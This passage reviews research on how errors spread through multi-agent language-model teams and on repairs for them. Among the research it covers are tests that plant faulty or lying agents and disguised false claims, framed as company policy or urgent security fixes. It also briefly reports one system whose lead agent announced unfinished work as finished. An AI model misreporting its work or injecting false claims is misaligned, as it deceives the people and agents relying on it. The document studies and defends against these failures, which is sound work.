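A benchmark that records only final answers can give the same score to a team that communication helped and one that it harmed. The final error rate depends both on how many wrong answers the team corrects and on how many right ones it spoils. Suppose one team starts with 40 percent of its answers wrong and corrects a quarter of them without spoiling any right ones. It ends with 30 percent wrong. Another team starts with 20 percent wrong, corrects none and spoils an eighth of its right answers. It also ends with 30 percent wrong.

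A higher score may also just reflect more computation. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared teams with independent copies of the same agent, using the same number of tokens for both. Its strictest standard, pass@n, counts a task as solved if any of n independent copies solves it. Choosing among those copies' answers can't beat that standard, so a team that exceeds it must have gained something from communication.

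When all the agents had the same information, none of the existing methods tested beat a majority vote with the same token budget. When each agent held different facts, teams that forwarded those facts beat pass@n by about a third with a 27-billion-parameter model. This difference may help explain the results of the two blackboard studies. The file agents of Salemi and colleagues had different files, so they had much to share with the main agent. The agents in LbMAS all received the same question, and sharing their reasoning gave them only a small lead over the best debate team.

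Some performance gaps between architectures come from formatting rules rather than from what agents know or believe. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compared nine frameworks using the same underlying model. Requiring agents to write their plans in a fixed format reduced accuracy by up to 32 points because they often got the format wrong, although their reasoning was no worse. If one architecture in a comparison has stricter formatting rules than another, its lower score could easily be mistaken for a failure of coordination.

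*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested seven configurations on ten benchmarks. It states that its results describe complete configurations and don't measure the effect of any single component.

If a team answers 95 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly, errors made along the way can have led to wrong answers on at most 5 percent of the questions. If two teams differ only in what their agents can see, and the team that shares more scores higher, then the extra sharing did more good than harm on that benchmark. These results may not carry over to a shared store that lasts for months, because a benchmark usually starts each task with an empty one.

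Researchers could learn much more from the same benchmarks if they recorded each agent's answer before and after it read the other agents' answers. They could then separately count the wrong answers that became right and the right answers that became wrong, which the final score combines.

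## What records of real runs show

Unlike the final score, a run's trace preserves much of the information about where an error entered and which agents could have stopped it. As in the benchmark comparisons, the agents made the errors themselves.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT. Experts read 150 of the traces without a preset list of failures, named the problems they found, and grouped similar ones. Three annotators then tested the resulting definitions in rounds. In each round, they independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled the full collection, and its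 agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.77.

This produced 14 types of failure in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step, not knowing when to stop, disobeying the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
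| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

An earlier version of the study, quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), called the first group "specification issues". It was based on just over 200 traces and gave the three groups shares of 42, 37 and 21 percent. The groups stayed in the same order as the collection grew.

Three types of failure depend directly on how information moves. Agents withheld information in 0.85 percent of the recorded failures, ignored another agent's input in 1.9 percent, and lost the conversation history in 2.8 percent. In one case of withholding, a supervisor kept telling a phone agent to log in with the wrong kind of username. The phone agent had read that the username should be a phone number but didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask why the logins failed.

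These three types add up to less than 6 percent, but that is probably an undercount. To label a fact as withheld, an annotator has to notice that one agent had it and another needed it. The taxonomy also has no type for adopting another agent's false claim, so if the misread revenue figure reached the final report, an annotator would most likely record missing or incorrect verification.

The counts can't be used to rank architectures. The systems worked on different tasks, and Cemri and colleagues warn against comparing them. The percentages are also shares of all failures, not rates per run. Suppose two teams do the same number of runs. One has 100 failures, 10 of them from withheld facts, and the other has 20, with 5 from withheld facts. Withholding accounts for 10 percent of the first team's failures and 25 percent of the second's, although it caused twice as many failures in the first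 team.

Individual cases can still show how an architecture contributes to a failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* classifies some of its own runs using this taxonomy. In a team whose agents criticized one another, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a sequential pipeline, later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had supplied any real evidence.

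A newer taxonomy, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, which makes it hard to tell which behaviour is harmful. For example, agents may ignore each other just as often in successful runs, where the ignored agent was wrong.

### How a sender changes a receiver's risk

In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) used both successful and failed runs. Their method, Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), uses a completed trace to estimate each agent's probability of being wrong.

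Earlier methods treated an error as contamination, so a less reliable sender could never lower the receiver's estimated risk. IE-Prop allows for a receiver that rejects what it reads. For each message, it estimates two effects on the receiver's risk, δ₀ if the sender is right and δ₁ if the sender is wrong. It then weights them by r, the sender's own estimated risk:

log-odds that the receiver is wrong = b + the sum, over all senders, of [(1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁]

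Log-odds are another way to write a probability, where 0 means 50 percent and negative numbers mean less. The term b depends only on the receiver, for example on its stated confidence. A small neural network estimates the two effects from the question, both agents' roles and what they wrote.

In this invented example, b is −1, which corresponds to a risk of 27 percent, and the receiver has one sender. If the receiver accepts the message, δ₀ = −1 and δ₁ = 2. If it objects, δ₀ = 1.5 and δ₁ = −1. These values give the following risks.

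| What the receiver does | Sender's risk is 20% | Sender's risk is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the message | 20% | 52% |
| Objects to it | 50% | 22% |

Objecting is helpful when the sender is probably wrong but risky when the sender is probably right, so estimating the risk requires knowing both how reliable the sender is and how the receiver responded.

Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on three architectures, each with four agents. In the sequential team, each agent read only the previous agent's output. In the fully connected team, each agent read all earlier outputs, much as on a blackboard. In the hierarchical team, a summarizer combined answers that specialists had written independently. The agents were small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and they answered questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and the text-only part of WebQA (facts from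 web pages).

The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong final answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. In 46 of 54 comparisons on GSM8K and MedQA, IE-Prop scored higher than a model that saw the receiver's text but not the incoming messages. The average gain was about 0.02 in the sequential team, 0.07 in the fully connected team and 0.06 in the hierarchy.

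The messages therefore contain useful information, though the gains are modest. With the smallest model on MedQA, IE-Prop scored between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. The larger gain in the fully connected team doesn't show that interaction matters more there, because the teams also had different roles and prompts.

Tracking risk along the whole chain also helped in the sequential team. When the researchers replaced the sender's accumulated risk with an estimate from that sender's own signals, the average score fell from 0.655 to 0.631. The last agent in a chain never sees the early messages, so an estimate based only on its immediate sender misses some of the risk.

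A receiver can be wrong even when the sender is right, because it may misread the message or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ganguly and colleagues therefore looked separately at sequential MedQA runs in which the sender was right. IE-Prop scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.88 with the three model sizes. This test is easier than it looks because MedQA is multiple choice. When the sender is right, the receiver is wrong exactly when it picks a different option, so a method that only detected disagreement could score perfectly. In ordinary use, however, nobody knows in advance that the sender is right.

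The two effects also don't reliably measure what a right or wrong sender does. The researchers told the trained model which senders were actually right or wrong, then reversed those labels. The true labels should have produced better predictions, and they did in the sequential team, but in the hierarchy the reversed labels did better by 0.28. Extra training on the true labels fixed this but hardly changed the method's predictions in normal use. IE-Prop is therefore more useful for choosing which answers to recheck than for explaining how an error spread.

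### Finding the responsible agent and step

After a failed run, a developer usually wants to know which agent to fix. Researchers call this failure attribution, but they disagree on what makes an agent responsible.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. In the revenue example, that is the filings agent's misreading. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that there may be several steps in one run where a correction would have led to success. In the same example, the analyst could also have kept the error out of the report by checking the accounts.

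*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. By that standard, the failure step comes when the editor submits the report, because an agent could still have caught the misreading before then, so the editor is responsible. Under this definition, a team with more opportunities for correction will tend to have later failure steps, even if the original mistakes are the same. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of failure.

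*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the usual test set, Who&When, as 184 failed runs from two systems built on GPT-4o. Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step.

Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the exact step, because an agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) counts the agent as correct even if the method picks the wrong step by that agent. This can inflate scores for hierarchical teams. If a supervisor makes half of the decisive mistakes, a method that always blames the supervisor is right half the time without reading the trace.

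A newer method, *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026), replaces the language model that reads the log with a lightweight program that scores each step. The program found the right step more often than the language-model methods and took 79 percent less time than the fastest of them. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse as logs grow. Teams of hundreds of agents produce the longest logs, so these methods help least with the large teams whose developers most need them.

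### Stale reads and overwritten work

Developers who run such teams have published accounts, mostly of programming projects where the shared store is a codebase or a task list. A common fault in these projects is the stale read, in which an agent acts on a version of an item that another agent has since changed. If the first agent then saves its version, it may erase the newer work.

At Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, engineers first gave all agents equal status and one shared file. Each agent read what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it so that no two would take the same task. Lin (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Agents held locks for too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without locking it.

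The engineers then let agents read freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This stops an agent from overwriting changes it hasn't seen, and Lin found it more robust. But the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Carlini (2026), in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had more success with equal agents. Sixteen Claude agents worked without a supervisor in a shared repository managed by git, a program that records and combines changes to code. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after it. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git forced the second to choose another.

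This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. It stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and leaving a different random selection for each agent's tests. The agents then encountered different bugs, so they could divide the work without a change to the architecture.

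Carlini's agents used a shared store to produce a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux, so Cursor's failure is not good evidence against shared stores in general. Cursor's agents all needed the same file, while Carlini's made a separate claim for each task and git enforced the claims. Carlini's agents also had extensive tests to catch their mistakes.

Corrections need more coordination than new entries do. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, Meiklejohn (2026) explains this with the CALM theorem from distributed computing. Programs on different machines can reach a consistent result without coordinating if they only add information, but they have to coordinate if they also retract or update it. Agents can therefore add $420 million beside $4.2 billion without locks, but they need a rule about who changes what and when to withdraw $4.2 billion and everything built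 on it.

### From a shared file to planners and workers

Cursor replaced its agents of equal rank with a hierarchy, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026). A planner divides the project into tasks and can appoint planners for smaller parts. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no information about the other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a single report.

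Any fact missing from that report can be lost, so Cursor has workers include concerns, findings and departures from the plan as well as the work they did. Lin does not count how often the reports omit something or contain a mistake. Wrong messages caused trouble in earlier designs. In one, a plan fixed at the start sent some agents in the wrong direction until the next cycle. In another, the agent in charge announced that the work was finished when it wasn't.

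Cursor's hierarchy did without some central checks. The company had added an integrator to control quality and combine changes, but its engineers removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. They also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, one small mistake could halt the system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin says the error rate without the rule stayed "small and constant" but gives no figures.

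By July, Cursor had put shared stores back into the hierarchy. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) that planners unaware of one another had designed the same component in different ways. Other planners knew about each other but kept reversing each other's changes. Planners now record decisions in shared documents, and the code contains links to the decisions it depends on. If two documents conflict, another agent reconciles them, and the result reaches the affected code through the links, which are much like the support links in Hearsay-II.

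Cursor also has an experimental "Field Guide", written by the agents, whose index goes into every new agent's context. This spreads useful discoveries efficiently, but a false entry in the index would reach every new agent too. Anthropic's Claude Code mixes architectures as well. According to Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms*, its agent teams have a leader, a shared task list and an inbox for each agent.

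These accounts are mostly engineers' impressions. Cursor tried its early designs one after another, changing the instructions as it went, and Lin thinks prompts matter more than the models or the surrounding software. The accounts are good evidence that particular problems occur, but weak evidence about which change solved them.

### What the developers measured

In July, Cursor compared an old and a new version of its system by having both rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. The table shows the runs with the model Grok 4.5.

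| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Under 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Software packages created | 54 | 9 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same code in incompatible ways. The old system had three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language, which was clearly duplicated work.

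Conflicts fell mostly because the new system made far fewer changes, and the fall in conflicts per change was less sharp. The old system saved 68,000 changes in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace, with about one conflict per change. At a steady pace, the new system would have saved about 1,900 changes in four hours, with at most one conflict for every two changes.

After four hours, the new system's versions also passed more of the hidden tests, 73 to 85 percent compared with 11 to 77 percent for the old system's. But Cursor had changed many things at once, including the shared documents, the software that combines changes, a neutral agent for settling conflicts and the reviewers. The comparison can't show how much each change helped.

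Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured cooperation in teams of 10 to 80 agents that built a computer game in a shared repository. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that reached the main version fell steeply as teams grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high acceptance rate and a substantial amount of shared code. A low number of conflicts may therefore mean that agents are hardly working together.

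In some runs, Anthropic told the agents to follow a chief executive, and in others to form teams with set roles. Neither instruction made much difference. This was a weak test of hierarchy, since all the agents still had the same forum and repository.

Copies of one model also tended to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Agents that start with the same model and similar contexts may collide even before any of them has read a stale file.

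Anthropic also tested whether a group uses a fact that only one member has, like the market agent's ranking. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

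In a separate test, an agent had to rely on four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 made the right choice about 85 percent of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while accuracy with the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Anthropic notes that making agents more sceptical would help against the liar but would also make a group more likely to dismiss the one member who has the decisive fact. Lesser's group had faced the same problem with its trust settings, because the best-informed node could change during a run.

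## Tests of repairs

Making agents more sceptical of one another is also the simplest repair to test. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in the teams where they had planted a faulty agent.

### Suspicious agents

The Challenger is text added to every agent's instructions. It warns that a "vicious agent" is taking part and will deliberately produce errors, and tells each agent to judge every incoming message "safe" or "unsafe" before starting its own work. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and reads it along with the conversation so far. If it finds an error, it rewrites the message before passing it on.

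The table shows the percentage of programming tasks that Self-collaboration, the team of analyst, coder and tester, got right.

| Condition | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty coder | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors planted in messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract reports recovery of "up to 96.4%" of errors, which is the share of lost performance that the team regained, not the share of errors that an agent caught. The figure comes from the row with the faulty coder, which lowered the team's performance by 32.9 points. The two repairs together restored 31.7 of those points.

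The repairs did little harm when there was no planted fault. The Challenger lowered the score by 1.6 points, and the Inspector left it almost unchanged. The main drawback is extra computation, since the Inspector needs at least one more model call for every message.

Programming suits these repairs because an agent has the code and the problem statement, and can find a bug by working through them. An Inspector that reads only the conversation could not tell that the filings agent had misread the accounts, or restore a fact that no message contained. Huang and colleagues expect the repairs to work partly because all the agents run on the same model, so each can do some of the others' work. However, agents that run on the same model are also prone to missing the same errors.

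### Checking one claim at a time

Xie and colleagues put a checking layer between the agents and left the connections between them as they were. The layer handles each message in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims.
2. A small model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. It labels the claim green if it follows from the record, red if it contradicts the record, and yellow if it does neither.
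3. Depending on the mode, the layer either forwards yellow claims with a warning or checks them against a knowledge base. Forwarded claims stay out of the confirmed record.
4. If any claim is red, the layer returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it drops the red claim and sends the rest.

The researchers tested the layer in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph by planting one false claim in each run. They compared it with self-review, in which each agent rereads its own message before sending it.

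| Mode | Yellow claims it checks | Uninfected results | Usable and uninfected | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | None | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | Those from hub agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | All | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-review | Not applicable | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |

The paper's statement that the layer prevents infection in at least 89 percent of runs refers to these averages, and some individual settings did worse. In LangGraph, Speed mode kept only 58 percent of results clean when the false claim was presented as company policy, and even Strict mode kept only 77 percent clean when the claim was presented as an urgent security fix.

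The averages also include an easy case. In a third of the runs, the researchers inserted the false claim without disguising it, and in their earlier tests about 90 percent of such runs stayed clean without a defence. The disguised claims are a better test. About 2 percent of those runs stayed clean without a defence, and about 86 percent did with Speed mode.

With this protection, Speed mode uses roughly three times as many tokens as an undefended run, and Strict mode roughly eight times as many. An undefended run in a related test used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. The comparison is approximate because the layer's figures cover only successful runs.

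Xie and colleagues do not report how often the layer blocks true claims. The closest substitute is the share of runs that avoided infection but produced nothing usable, which averaged 1 or 2 percent. By that measure the layer did far better than AGrail, a guardrail that replaces whole messages it judges unsafe. AGrail kept 79 percent of results clean, but only 11 percent were both clean and usable. The measure doesn't count true claims that the layer sent back and the sender then successfully reworded. Every run also contained an attack, so the tests don't measure how much the layer would disrupt ordinary work.

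Detecting errors barely helped unless the layer could also block them. When it could only label claims, 3 percent of results stayed clean, about the same as with no defence, and the runs used 35,000 tokens. When the layer judged whole messages instead of separate claims, 40 percent stayed clean.

In the infection model's terms, the layer mostly kept agents from adopting a claim and did little to make them drop one they had already adopted. In LangGraph, Speed mode cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80 to 18 percent. The fitted δ, the rate at which agents drop a claim, did not rise.

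The layer is weakest against the first claim on a subject. In the revenue example, no confirmed claim contradicts $4.2 billion, so the figure gets a yellow label. Speed mode would forward it with a warning. Strict mode would look it up, which helps only if the knowledge base contains the accounts. In the experiments, the researchers built the knowledge base themselves.

The confirmed record can also contain errors. In a test of the small comparison model, only 80 percent of the claims it labelled green followed from the evidence. A false claim that enters the record this way becomes a standard for judging later claims, so the layer may send true ones back for correction.

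### Edits that a program can check

PatchBoard, Zhang and colleagues' system, applies its checks to a shared board. Before work starts, an "architect" agent writes a blueprint that lists the board's fields, what each role may read or change, and which changes activate which agents. From then on, an ordinary program controls the board, and agents can change it only by submitting a structured edit, such as an instruction to replace the value in one field.

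The program first checks the edit's format and whether the agent may write to that field. An agent can make its edit conditional, for example on the field still holding the value it read earlier, which guards against stale reads. The program then applies the edit to a temporary copy of the board and tests the copy against the blueprint's rules. The copy replaces the board only if it passes. Whether or not it passes, a log records the agent, the edit and the outcome, so a developer can later replay how the board reached its final state.

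The researchers tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as putting a clean apple on a table. PatchBoard completed 533 of 630 runs, compared with 388 for Flock, another blackboard system, and 194 for a LangGraph team with a supervisor. It also used the fewest tokens per completed task, at 45,500, compared with 64,200 for Flock and 368,300 for LangGraph. The checks used few tokens. In a sample run of 40,300 tokens, the blueprint used 2,800, and the rules and field descriptions in the agents' prompts used 600.

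Checking edits explains only part of this success. PatchBoard also limits each agent's view to a small part of the board, and removing that limit lowered performance about as much as removing the structured edits did.

As the earlier fault tests showed, an edit can pass every check and still contain a false claim. On 240 HotpotQA questions, which require agents to support their answers with evidence, PatchBoard was about as accurate as the other two systems. Flock made the fewest unsupported claims of the three systems.

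Stricter rules would not reliably catch such claims. In the revenue example, the blueprint might forbid any company's revenue from exceeding the market total, but the claim would pass because $4.2 billion is less than the $6 billion total. A rule that the fifth-largest company can't hold more than 20 percent of a market would catch the mistake, because four companies have to be at least as large. But the architect would have to foresee that such a rule might be useful, because it writes the blueprint before any agent has found the ranking.

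### Asking again

In 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two protections against lost and damaged messages. One resends requests that have not arrived and suppresses duplicates, so that a repeated instruction to buy something doesn't cause two purchases. The other checks whether the evidence an agent receives is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

The two protections, resending messages and checking evidence, fixed entirely different failures. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, resending fixed 72 and checking fixed the other 34. Resending raised the success rate from 0 to 100 percent when messages went missing or arrived twice. Checking raised it from 56 to 100 percent when evidence was incomplete.

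Checking also removed errors that did not show up in the final score. In one test, the flat workflow completed every task, but in 97 percent of the runs an agent accepted wrong evidence. The evidence check eliminated these cases. Eliminating them could matter if the team keeps its intermediate results for later tasks.

The researchers then let the fault strike more than once. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded in each condition.

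| Where the fault struck | Chain, unprotected | Chain, protected | Flat, unprotected | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First handoff | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First handoff and all repeat deliveries | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fetching evidence again works only if the new copy can arrive undamaged. If each delivery had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, three attempts would all fail only 0.1 percent of the time. But if the same faulty component handles every delivery, retrying doesn't help. The evidence check still detects the damage, but there is no undamaged copy to use instead.

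Nor does asking again help if the filings agent misreads the accounts in the same way each time.

Compared with fetching the evidence again in every run, checking first and fetching only when necessary saved two web requests per fault-free run, or 13 to 15 percent of the total, without reducing success.

### Choosing where to intervene

A team may not have the resources to check every step. Yu and colleagues used REPA, their model of how errors pass through a workflow, to choose a single agent to help.

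In one experiment they disabled some of the agents and allowed themselves to restore the original instructions of one. The agent whose output has changed most is not always the right choice, because it may only be reacting to bad input. REPA therefore subtracts the decline it would expect from the agents upstream:

unexplained decline = the agent's own decline − the decline expected from upstream

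Suppose the analyst's work gets worse by 0.8 and the editor's by 0.7. If REPA estimates that the analyst's decline accounts for 0.6 of the editor's, only 0.1 of the editor's decline is unexplained, so REPA picks the analyst. Restoring the agent it picked raised accuracy from 17 to 31 percent, close to the intact team's 32 percent. This worked better than restoring the last agent, a random agent or the agent that had changed most.

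However, the method needs a healthy run of the same question for comparison, which developers seldom have. The faults were also easy to recognize because a disabled agent produced a placeholder. The observer judged only whether an agent had contributed something of substance and counted wrong answers as contributions, so an agent that confidently reported $4.2 billion would have looked healthy.

In another experiment, the researchers retrieved documents relevant to the question and gave them only to the agent that REPA selected. Accuracy was an average of 19 percentage points higher than in teams with no retrieval, and token use was 16 percent higher. This guided retrieval used only 55 to 60 percent as many tokens as giving the documents to every agent. Compared with that approach, its accuracy was 2 points lower with one model, 4 points higher with another, and more than 2 points lower with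 the third.

This is good evidence that a team doesn't have to send everything to everyone, but it doesn't show that guided retrieval corrects errors that are already spreading, because the researchers planted no errors in these runs and the gain came from supplying missing information. They also did not compare the agent REPA selected with a randomly chosen one in this experiment, so some of the gain might come from giving the documents to any one agent.

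### Withdrawing a claim and what rests on it

None of these repairs removes the conclusions a team has already drawn from a false claim. In 1979 Doyle published a program for that purpose, the truth maintenance system, which stores each belief with its reasons.

A reason is a list of other beliefs. A belief is "in" if all the beliefs on at least one of its lists are in, and otherwise it is "out". When a user or program withdraws a belief, the system rechecks every belief that cites it, then every belief that cites those, and so on. A conclusion stays in if it has another good reason. If it goes out, the system keeps it in storage, so it can return without being derived again if its reason is restored. Hearsay-II also passed changes along links between hypotheses, but the changes were to credibility ratings. Doyle's system only marks beliefs as in or out.

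Withdrawing a belief is different from asserting its opposite. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) traces this distinction to the formal theory of belief revision, which treats removing a belief as a separate operation. If the filings agent doubts its reading, it can immediately withdraw its revenue figure of $4.2 billion, leaving the team without a figure until the agent has reread the accounts.

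On a board, the withdrawal would have these effects:

| Entry | Reasons | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue is $4.2 billion | The accounts, as the filings agent read them | Out |
| 2. The market is worth $6 billion | Industry statistics | In |
| 3. The company ranks fifth | Trade ranking | In |
| 4. Its market share is 70 percent | 1 and 2 | Out |
| 5. The forecast | 4 | Out |
| 6. The advice to stay away | 5 | Out |

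Software can do all of this without calling a language model. For each entry, it needs a permanent identifier, a version number, and a list of the other entries used to produce it. The withdrawal identifies the bad conclusions but doesn't replace them, so the analyst and the editor still have to redo their work after the filings agent posts $420 million.

With private messages, no agent has the whole list. The filings agent has a record of sending the revenue to the analyst, but no record that the editor relied on it. The withdrawal therefore has to follow the claim's path from the filings agent to the analyst to the editor. Each agent needs a record of which message every claim came from and where it sent the results. The identifiers also have to stay attached when a claim is reworded, because the editor received "70 percent", not the revenue. If the analyst has ended, or has lost its records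 in compaction, the withdrawal never reaches the editor.

In a hierarchy, the supervisor can trace the figure through its own instructions, but its records do not cover what a subagent concluded internally before reporting.

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) specifies that each message in a chain should preserve the claim, its source, the evidence, whether the evidence supports the claim, and the stages the claim has passed through. Its measure scores each stage separately, which can make a chain look more reliable than it is. If each of four agents independently kept these records intact 95 percent of the time, all four would do so in only 81 percent of chains. The checks also compare an agent's records only with those it received, so a false claim can still have perfect provenance.

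The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds that the record of a withdrawn claim should include what triggered the withdrawal, the evidence against the claim, the later claims and actions it affected, and the steps taken to recover.

### Can language models keep the records?

Models can record what each value was built on when the calculations are simple. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested two models on this. Among 4,166 correctly calculated values, they left out a necessary source only five times, and none of these omissions hid a value that needed updating. With one of the models, 16 outdated values went unnoticed because either the value itself or one it was based on had been calculated wrongly.

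Models are less dependable when they are left to do the recording themselves. In the shared-memory experiments by Li and colleagues, agents running on Claude Opus 5 declared relying on an existing entry for 189 of the claims they proposed, while agents running on a Qwen model never declared relying on one.

A developer could instead have software log everything each agent reads. On a board where every agent reads everything, the log would link each new entry to all earlier ones, so withdrawing one figure would cast doubt on nearly everything written after it. With private messages, the log would link each new message to fewer earlier ones, because each agent receives less.

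Even a perfect reading log can miss dependencies because, as *MemShift* (2026) points out, some conclusions depend on records that the agent did not read when it wrote them. Suppose the analyst writes that no company holds more than a third of the market. A later entry about a company nobody had considered could make that false, although the entry is not among the statement's sources. *MemShift* also warns that rebuilding an entry with a language model loses information, whereas a conventional program that reruns a calculation gets the same result each time.

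Several systems from 2026 use language models to find such connections. *TRACE* (2026), which manages memory in multi-agent systems, applies explicit withdrawals directly. For other new information, a scanner proposes many earlier statements that might no longer hold, and a verifier checks each one and the new information against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, but a later conversation about trains does not. *PACMI* (2026) also uses a model to infer how new evidence affects old memories, within fixed rules. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts the reasons from dialogue but sees only part of the store, so it may miss some. Doyle's system could follow its links mechanically because the program that drew the conclusions had supplied them. In these newer systems, a model's misjudgement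 can keep a false conclusion or remove a true one.

Rollback returns the whole team to a state saved before the error, so there is no need to identify dependencies. But it also discards sound work done since then. If the market agent posted its ranking after the misread revenue, restoring the earlier board would delete the ranking too. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes tools such as AgentGit and Shepherd, which can replay or branch from recorded states. It also describes DART, which restores only to points that are consistent with later dependencies and with actions already taken.

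Research on rollback has focused on single agents. In June 2026, the survey *Always-On Agents* found no established account of what rollback should mean when several agents share the work. One agent may return to an earlier state while another continues from a message that is no longer part of the restored history. Actions outside the team are even harder to undo. If the editor has already sent the report to the client, restoring the board does not recall it, and the team has to send a correction.
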